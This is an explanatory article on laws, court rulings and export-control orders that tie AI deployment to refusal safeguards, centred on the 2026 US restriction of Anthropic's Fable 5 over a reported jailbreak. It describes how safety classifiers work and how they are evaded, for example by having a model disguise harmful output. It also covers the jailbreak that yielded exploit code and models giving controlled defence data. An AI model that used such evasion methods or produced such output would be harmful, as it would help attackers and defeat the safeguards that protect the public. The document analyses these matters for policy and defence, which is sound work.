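# Legal permission to deploy AI that depends on refusal safeguards continuing to work

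## What does it mean for permission to depend on refusals?

Some laws, government orders and court rulings allow a company to offer an AI model only while the model reliably refuses to produce certain things, such as attack code, the text of copyrighted books, sexual images of real people, or help with biological weapons. A refusal safeguard is any measure that stops a model from producing a certain kind of output. A safeguard condition is a legal rule, order or agreement that lets a company offer a model only while its refusal safeguards meet some standard.

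In a clear example from June 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released one model under two names. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that attackers could do serious damage with it. Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards, went to a small group of security organisations. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, which Anthropic said was acceptable because Fable 5 would not do the dangerous work. The US government also treated the release as acceptable only if the safeguards worked. Within days it restricted the model after a report that researchers had got past them, and it lifted the restriction on 30 June, once Anthropic had built a new filter and government researchers had tested it. Anthropic kept the same arrangement for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and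 Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) again presents as two configurations of a single model.

### How a model comes to refuse

Developers produce refusals in layers. The innermost layer is the model's own tendency to decline dangerous requests, which the developer trains into its parameters. The outer layers surround the model, usually on the developer's servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are publicly available, can run it without the outer layers.

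Refusal safeguards rely heavily on safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block the ones they rate as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a design with two classifiers, one that checks what the user sends and one that checks the model's answer as it is being written. Both are trained on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written account of which content is harmful and which is permissible, so they can be updated by rewriting the constitution and training again. An attacker may get past a classifier that sees only the answer by getting the model to disguise harmful content as something innocent. The later *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) therefore uses classifiers that assess each answer in the context of the conversation. To save computation, it runs the more demanding check only on exchanges that a simpler one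 has already flagged.

Any classifier will block some harmless requests (false positives) and miss some harmful ones, and a developer who wants fewer misses has to accept more false positives. Anthropic at first set Fable 5 to block nearly every biology question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company loosened this in August. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt benign uses, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful and ambiguous research questions. In the company's tests, blocks on biology questions fell by about 85%.

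When a classifier stops Fable 5 from answering, a less capable model can answer instead. The user sees a notice, and the reply shows the name of the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The checks also cover files and web pages that the model reads, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a block. Rerouting still counts as a refusal safeguard because it is meant to keep the stronger model's abilities out of the answer.

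Monitoring comes last. Anthropic retains all traffic with its strongest models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests. This doesn't prevent the first bad answer, but it helps the company find and fix weaknesses in its safeguards, which matters wherever the law includes a duty to correct.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past a model's refusal safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only requests the company had blocked out of caution, from narrow ones, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden outputs. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 at the end of June, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one during a short testing period before launch. The company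 also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

Safeguards can also fail without a jailbreak, as when a classifier misses a plainly worded harmful request. A lawyer may see this failure quite differently from a jailbreak, because no third party set out to defeat the safeguard, which leaves only the company and its product to consider.

### Five legal forms

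The most direct form is prior approval, or a licence, under which the company may not offer the model until an authority agrees. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 is the closest example, though an imperfect one. The news outlet Transformer argued in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that the government had "effectively established a licensing regime", and objected that it had done so after the release and without agreed thresholds for what makes a model too dangerous. Under a true licence, a company that offers a model without approval breaks the law even if its safeguards are flawless.

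Legislators can also exempt systems with adequate safeguards from a ban. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems built to generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual material involving children. It also bans systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material if they lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent that and to correct misuse. The provider decides whether its safeguards are adequate, without needing prior official approval, and bears the risk of being wrong. The regulation's preamble lists refusal training, output controls, content filters and abuse detection among the measures that may count, which covers each of the layers described above.

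In the loosest form of dependence, a working safeguard is a fact that helps a defendant in court. *Order on Fair Use* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, concerned three authors who had sued Anthropic for training its models on their books. The judge assumed, as the authors argued, that the models had memorised the books almost word for word. He still held that the training was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He noted that Anthropic had put software between the model and the public to keep infringing text from reaching users, and compared this to the limits Google placed on the snippets its book search displays. If infringing text had reached users, he wrote, the authors "would have a different case". The ruling doesn't oblige Anthropic to keep its filters running, but it gives the company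 a strong reason to do so.

A safeguard condition can also be a term of a settlement or court order. Music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics, and the two sides resolved part of the dispute through a *Stipulation and Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails and apply consistent ones to new models. It may change them if the changes "do not materially diminish the efficacy" of the guardrails. If the publishers report that lyrics are getting through, Anthropic must investigate and reply in writing, saying either how and when it will address the problem or that it does not intend to. The publishers may then return to the court.

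Finally, a statute can make a company's own published policy enforceable, as California's SB 53 does. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill explains that developers with revenues above $500 million that train models on enough computing power must write, publish and comply with a framework for dealing with catastrophic harms. The state's Attorney General may seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. If a developer's framework promises that its models will refuse to help with biological weapons, breaking that promise can violate state law.

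### Checked once or continuously, result or effort

An authority can check safeguards once, at release, or the law can require them to keep working for as long as the model is available. The difference matters more for AI than for most products because developers change their safeguards after launch and attackers keep looking for ways through. A regulator who had approved Fable 5's biology filter in June would have approved a much stricter filter than the one users encountered in August. SB 53 imposes both kinds of duty. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, but it must comply with its framework continuously. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes that the developer must also review that framework at least once a year. The EU ban applies to placing a system on the market or putting it into service,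 which suggests a check at release, but it also refers to correcting "observed or reported misuse", so a provider cannot safely stop work on launch day.

The law can require either a result or an effort. Under a result condition, the company is in breach if the forbidden output appears, however hard it tried to prevent it. Under an effort condition, the company is in breach if its measures are less than reasonable, and a regulator may be able to act before anyone is harmed.

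The clearest result condition so far comes from the Netherlands. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) concerned Grok, an xAI chatbot that users of the social media platform X had used to undress people in photographs. The judge forbade xAI to generate such images of Dutch residents without their consent, barred X from offering Grok while it generates them, and set a penalty of €100,000 a day for each company, up to €10 million. The companies had argued that nobody can technically guarantee complete compliance. The judge rejected this argument, partly because they also claimed that their safeguards had made some of the forbidden images impossible; he replied, in effect, that if this were true they would never have to pay. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, stresses that the companies lost because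 they had not shown their measures to be effective. The prohibition nevertheless applies to the output itself, even though the judge's reasoning concerned the companies' efforts to prevent it.

The EU ban is a demanding effort condition. Under the preamble, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden material. A company that worked hard but achieved little would fail that test. The lyrics agreement instead measures effort against Anthropic's own earlier performance.

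### One leak in 10,000

Suppose users send a company's chatbot 1,000 requests a day for output that a given rule forbids. The chatbot refuses 9,999 of every 10,000 and answers the other one.

Under an order like the one from the Amsterdam District Court, the company running this chatbot would face large penalties. The chance of at least one leak on a given day is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%, which comes to roughly 35 days a year and €3.5 million in penalties. With the same safeguards but 50,000 requests a day, the company would average five leaks daily, hardly ever have a day without one, and reach the €10 million cap in a little over three months. A judge might overlook a single stray image, but the order's wording doesn't guarantee that.

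Under the EU ban, the same chatbot is probably lawful if its safeguards match the best available and the company acts on reports. Much depends on whether the leaks are random. If repeating a successful request usually brings a refusal, the forbidden output is hard to call reproducible. If one phrasing works every time, the output is plainly reproducible, and a company that learns of the phrasing and does nothing is likely to be breaking the law.

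Under a licence, permission depends on what the authority will accept. The US government lifted its order on Fable 5 when the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, a looser figure than 99.99%. The two figures are not really comparable, because the 99% covers only attempts with one known technique, while the 99.99% covers every forbidden request. Still, an authority that accepted the first figure might well approve this chatbot.

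In a copyright suit over training, the leak would not by itself make the service unlawful. But the company could no longer tell the judge that no infringing text reaches users, and the owner of the leaked text could sue over the answer that contained it. The judge in the authors' case did not have to decide whether the training would still be fair use after such a leak.

Under the lyrics agreement, whether the company is in breach depends on how often its chatbot leaked lyrics before. Suppose it now leaks them once in 10,000 requests. If it used to leak them once in 1,000, the company has improved its guardrails and has not broken its undertaking. If it used to leak them once in 100,000 and a change to the guardrails caused the increase, the company has very likely broken it.

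Under SB 53, whether a company commits a violation when its model gives a forbidden answer depends on what the company promised in its framework, and only the catastrophic harms covered by the statute count. The answer is a violation if the framework says the model will never give it, but probably not if the framework says the company will take appropriate steps to reduce the risk. A cautious legal department therefore has good reason to prefer the second wording.

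## Why was Claude Fable 5 withdrawn and then allowed back in June 2026?

The US government restricted Fable 5 because officials believed that Amazon researchers had bypassed its refusal safeguards and that the underlying model was too dangerous for foreign adversaries to access. They lifted the restriction after 18 days, once Anthropic had built its new filter and promised closer cooperation. The two sides never publicly agreed on whether the bypass had been dangerous.

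### The executive order of 2 June

A week before the release, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

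Nothing in that part of Trump's order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer limits only what the new framework can justify. A later section preserves the powers that agencies already hold by law, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

The order is also about what a model can do and sets no standard for refusal safeguards. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June, it had no agreed measure of how well Fable's safeguards had to work.

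According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped to red-team the safeguards (deliberately try to make them fail) for thousands of hours in total. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the US government had approved the release, a claim that comes only from Anthropic's side.

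### From the Amazon report to the shutdown

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, documented a jailbreak while testing the new model. The jailbreak gave access to information useful in a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic about it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading laboratory's models, not just Anthropic's.

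Jeffrey Kessler heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. He told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026).

On Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The two sides give different accounts of the hours that followed. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company got a 90-minute deadline and no earlier hint that the government saw a national security threat. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior officials told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to work with them and imposed controls only as a last resort. Both accounts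 could be roughly true if a day of calls ended in a short ultimatum.

The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an is-informed letter, a notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States because US law treats releasing controlled technology to them as an export, known as a deemed export.

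Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, though lawyers doubt that the act covers a model that customers use only over the internet.

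Kessler told the committee that an is-informed letter also does not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications involve, and this letter had no interagency review.

Americans could still lawfully use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so by 10 that evening it had switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. British hospitals, companies and researchers were among those who lost access, according to the MP Al Carns. A legal technology company with staff in Canada later sued the US government. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. That data might let Anthropic comply with a similar order without cutting off Americans.

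### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's account on X the following weekend. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had reluctantly issued the order because Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered. CyberScoop reported that officials also reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too.

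In its first statement, Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow. It said the model had identified a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, that other public models could find without any bypass. In a fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

By then Anthropic had run the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All three could also produce the exploit demonstration, as could every other model Anthropic tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and four older or smaller Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7). Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work and to none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. It classed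 the jailbreak as minor, one that reached only a task the safeguards block out of caution.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, read a copy of the Amazon paper that Anthropic showed her. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote on X (quoted in Ma, 2026), and she described what the model had done as something defenders need. She went further than Anthropic, which does count the technique as a jailbreak. In an open letter, over 80 security experts and executives, some of them from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

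The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's account of what the technique unlocked. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but it named the models, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the tests. The government has published no contrary evidence. If the NSA did verify Amazon's findings, it may have confirmed only that the technique worked, which Anthropic does not deny.

Officials had a better argument about what might come next. One of them told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. On this view, it matters little that GPT-5.5 can perform the same task, because someone who bypasses its safeguards gets access to a less capable model. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* similarly argues that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous for the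 public without safeguards, so the government faced a foreseeable risk if people could easily bypass them. That argument depends on how easily people could do so, and the UK institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak before the release is more troubling on that point than anything known about Amazon's report.

Sacks's charge that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw is harder to judge. By every account, Amodei argued against withdrawing the model. But Anthropic, working with the government, took until the end of June to train and test a new classifier, which suggests that nobody could have produced a proper fix on the afternoon of 12 June. Withdrawal was probably the only demand the company could have met in time.

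The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had never raised this with the company. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Trust had suffered when Anthropic told officials it had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that would get an earlier Mythos model. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked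 it to.

Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with that dispute. If the dispute or suspicions about China did influence officials, the failure of the safeguards was only part of the reason for the order, and better safeguards alone might not have prevented it.

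### What the government asked for and what it accepted

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Sacks wrote that weekend that the problem "should be easily resolved", but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass. Many security experts share Anthropic's view that such guardrails are impossible with current technology. Taken literally, the demand would have kept Fable 5 off the market indefinitely, along with any other model officials thought equally dangerous.

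Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, then met Lutnick and other senior officials while Amodei stayed in the background, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns.

Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back first. In a letter of 26 June, he wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place and that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to a list of named organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and did not lift the restrictions on Fable 5.

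Mythos 5 was released first even though it had fewer refusal safeguards than Fable 5. The government could control who used it, and Anthropic described the approved users as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 was for anyone with an account, so it depended far more on its refusals.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He cited the Bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion is the export-control term for a product reaching someone who should not have it. Lutnick also wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", even though the administration had just disclaimed preclearance.

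The main technical change was the new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information too limited to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5 to block far more harmless requests than any earlier model.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic reports that they agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that includes the old safeguards, as Anthropic's wording implies, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the order. This account of their verdict comes from the company they were testing, and CAISI may not have been free to publish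 its own. The Center for AI Safety mentions reports that officials had told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give designated government partners early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share the resulting safeguards for independent testing. It will also join the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that Trump's order of 2 June created.
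- It will set up teams for joint research on AI security and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Lutnick's letter lists the company's commitments more briefly. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes them as detecting and addressing security risks, working with the government on standards for current and future releases, and reporting malicious activity. None of them requires a specific block rate, so a later developer could not safely assume that matching Anthropic's 99% would be enough.

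Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks, and it has begun drafting a scale for rating their severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A common scale might let the government tolerate minor jailbreaks but not major ones, though Lutnick did not commit to using one.

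### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and released a preview to those partners on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 received its partial clearance.

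A source told Axios that the government stepped in over GPT-5.6 because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure that companies had adequate safeguards for such powerful models. Nobody had reported a jailbreak as the reason. Lutnick had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that week and wanted all the relevant parts of the government to test and approve the model.

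OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the order against Anthropic, and the public record shows only a request, with no is-informed letter. Refusing would still have been risky, because Anthropic's two best models were under export controls. Altman told staff in a memo that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, and that he hoped to make GPT-5.6 more widely available a couple of weeks later.

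### Review of new models by autumn 2026

The agencies finished the framework required by the June order on schedule, by 1 August, a White House official told Semafor. The framework is voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a way to test the hacking capabilities of advanced American models, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* adds that the order asks companies to share previews of powerful models before public release. Under the order, the Commerce Department is only one of the bodies that the agencies consult in designing the framework, and the director of the NSA decides which models it covers. Claims that Commerce gained a mandatory review of new models in August therefore do not fit this record.

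The details of the framework are secret. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune on 4 August that the White House showed it to a select group of companies that day and had no plans to publish it. Companies outside the group had to decide whether to join a review whose terms they had not seen. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was calling for publication, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Those developers arguably most need to know the rules in advance, because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

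The review is voluntary, and a developer can lawfully release a new model without it unless a letter like Lutnick's arrives, but the developer has to consider that possibility. Soon after the June order against Anthropic, an administration official told Axios that any future model above the Mythos level would have to go through the government before release. In July Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

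The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and whether it bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a bar could keep the UK's AI Security Institute from testing the next model as it tested Fable 5. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders also cannot tell whether reviewers examine a model's refusal safeguards or only its hacking ability.

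## Does export control law reach a model's answers?

US export control law probably covers some of the answers an AI model can give. It is much more doubtful that the law also covers access to the model, which the June 2026 order against Anthropic restricted, and no court has ruled on that question. If the law controls only particular answers, a company can comply by making its model reliably refuse to give them. But if it controls access, the company needs a licence however well the model refuses, and good safeguards can only help persuade officials to grant one.

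### What counts as controlled information

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other defence articles on the US Munitions List. BIS, part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. Both also cover information. ITAR "technical data" is information necessary to design, develop, produce or operate a defence article. EAR "technology" is information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

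Neither definition depends on who or what produced the information. In Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, the Law Reform Institute points out that a detailed schematic for a missile guidance system is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document, and concludes that existing law clearly covers AI outputs. The information still has to be specific enough to qualify. Mayer Brown notes that the EAR use "required" where the underlying statute uses "necessary", and a general physics lesson is unlikely to meet either standard.

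One objection to applying export controls to a model's answers is that models learn largely from public material, which both the EAR and the ITAR exclude. The EAR exclude information that anyone can get and pass on freely, including information on public websites. The ITAR exclusion is narrower and depends on specific channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and university research that is ordinarily published. The same web page could therefore be free of EAR controls and still count as ITAR technical data.

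The institute also argues that a model can combine scattered public facts into something that no publication contains, and that an answer to one user is not a publication. This seems right, but it makes the rules very hard to apply, because someone would have to establish whether the substance of a particular answer had already been published.

The institute tested whether this problem already exists, working with an expert who had previously analysed for the State Department whether items fall under ITAR. They asked publicly available models from four leading US developers about several categories of defence article. Every model produced information that would likely count as ITAR technical data in at least one category. The testers asked straightforward questions without jailbreaks, so the safeguards failed in ordinary use.

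The tests do not show how often such failures happen, and nobody built anything from the answers to check that they were accurate. The institute withheld the categories to avoid helping people evade the rules, so outsiders cannot check the expert's classifications.

### Who exports an answer?

Suppose a user in China asks an American model for controlled technical data and receives it. The user is the recipient, so somebody else must be the exporter. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". ITAR doesn't define the term explicitly but implies a similar meaning.

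The institute thinks the best candidate is the company that develops and runs the model, because it decides which safeguards to install, whom to screen and who gets access. A developer could reply that it never chose to send that answer and did not know what it would contain. The institute accepts that the developer's control is imperfect but still regards it as control. It leaves aside open-weight models, because their developers may have no part in running them.

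Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government does not have to prove intent or carelessness. A developer is not automatically excused because a user tricked its model with a jailbreak. Criminal liability requires proof of a guilty state of mind. For civil liability, the institute reads existing law as already imposing a result condition, with no permitted failure rate, on every American company whose model can produce controlled information.

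No filter could easily meet that condition, because the legality of an answer also depends on who receives it. In the institute's example, the same transfer needs no licence for a Canadian in Canada, may need a deemed-export licence for a South African in the United States, and may be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about their identity and location. Even when they are honest, an expert can take hours to classify a single piece of information. Refusing every question near a controlled subject would block many questions about aerospace, advanced manufacturing and computing, because the two regimes cover much of those fields.

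The institute therefore recommends that regulators not demand zero failures. It says they should set stricter expectations for the most sensitive technologies than for ordinary dual-use information, and take into account what foreign models can already do.

Developers also face this problem inside their own offices, because foreign employees may use early versions of a model before the company has added its safeguards. Giving one of them an answer containing controlled information could be a deemed export. Universities and defence contractors manage similar risks with technology control plans, which combine staff screening, access limits, training, logs and audits. The institute thinks AI companies could do the same. Outside testing raises the issue too, because many of the best people to red-team a model's biology safeguards are foreign nationals. A Lawfare article on biosecurity evaluations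 warns that export controls can apply when Americans share certain biological information with foreign experts, even in an office in San Francisco.

### Weights, answers and access

A government could control an AI model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its individual answers, or access to the running model. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguished these three options soon after the June order in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He thinks export law applies most clearly to the weights, because they are the technology itself and anyone with enough computing power can run a copy.

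The Biden administration took that route in January 2025, when BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* added an entry for model weights to the control list. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule left open-weight models uncontrolled, along with closed models less powerful than the best open ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

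Export controls on the model's weights would do little to restrict Fable 5's users, because the weights stay on the company's servers. The controls would mainly affect foreign employees who work directly with the weights, who Rozenshtein notes may include the researchers needed to fix a faulty safeguard. Refusals hardly matter to this kind of control, since anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without its filters.

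An individual answer is easy to identify as a transfer because the user receives the text, but it is hard to decide whether that text contains controlled information.

Access is the hardest to fit into the rules. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user receives neither, because the user sends a prompt and gets a reply without seeing the weights, the architecture or the code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not one. The EAR also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

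BIS has taken the same approach to cloud services. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when the firm wrote at the end of June.

Commerce's best reply is that access allows distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models this way. Harvard Law Review rejects this argument by comparing access to object code, which does not count as a release merely because someone might laboriously reconstruct what is behind it. The comparison isn't perfect, because on Anthropic's account distillation is already happening. But distillation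 takes a huge number of questions, so it is a weak reason to treat one customer's ordinary session as a release of the whole model.

### The June letter's two grounds

The letter was still secret when Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, and Bloomberg published it the next day. Its licence requirement applied to any "foreign person", according to the text reproduced in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Under the EAR, that term excludes lawful permanent residents of the United States but covers nearly every other non-citizen.

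Lutnick relied partly on a power over emerging technologies in *§ 4817* of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). This section sets up an interagency process for identifying technologies essential to national security, which must include a period for public comment. Commerce must then control those technologies, and may use interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress therefore expressly allowed letters like Lutnick's, but for technology that agencies have identified through that process. Nothing public shows that they had identified Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

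Within a week, four House members from both parties asked Commerce whether it had followed the required process and, if not, what authority it had to bypass it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked which technical evaluations lay behind the order, whether other public models had the same capability, and what criteria would decide when access could resume. The head of BIS later testified that the order had no interagency review, which does not help the government on the first question.

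Section 4817 also contains a limit that has received less attention. Commerce may not use the section to control anything described in section 1702(b), a provision of US sanctions law that protects "informational materials", among other things. This protection, known as the Berman Amendment, therefore limits Commerce's power over emerging technology. The Harvard essay overstates Commerce's power by treating the protection as one that the EAR lack. The essay also suggests that Fable and its answers are arguably informational materials, but no court has tested that.

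Lutnick's other ground, a rule on military intelligence, avoids both difficulties. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. Military-intelligence *use* is essentially limited to work on listed military items, but a military-intelligence *user* can be any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces. The risk of diversion to such a user is enough, so a Chinese military unit that wanted Fable 5 for hacking could fall within the rule.

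Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the claimed risk some factual basis. It objects to the order's breadth, because a rule tied to particular countries had never before been the basis for a licence requirement covering every foreign person in the world. A hostile agency can open an account from anywhere, and Commerce could defend the order on that ground. But the same is true of every online service, so accepting this defence would leave the rule's list of countries with little effect.

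BIS reviews licence applications under § 744.22 with a presumption of denial, so the order was closer to a ban than an ordinary licence requirement is.

Both grounds also require an export of something the EAR cover. Mayer Brown describes the order as the first time Commerce has treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier. The letter did not identify any controlled item whose development, production or use requires Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

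The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could also rely on the EAR's exception for widely disseminated software. This argument looks weaker than the essay's others. Anthropic let the public use Fable 5 but never distributed the software, and it would be awkward to claim both that users never received the model and that the company had published it.

### Why a blanket ban turns on the filters

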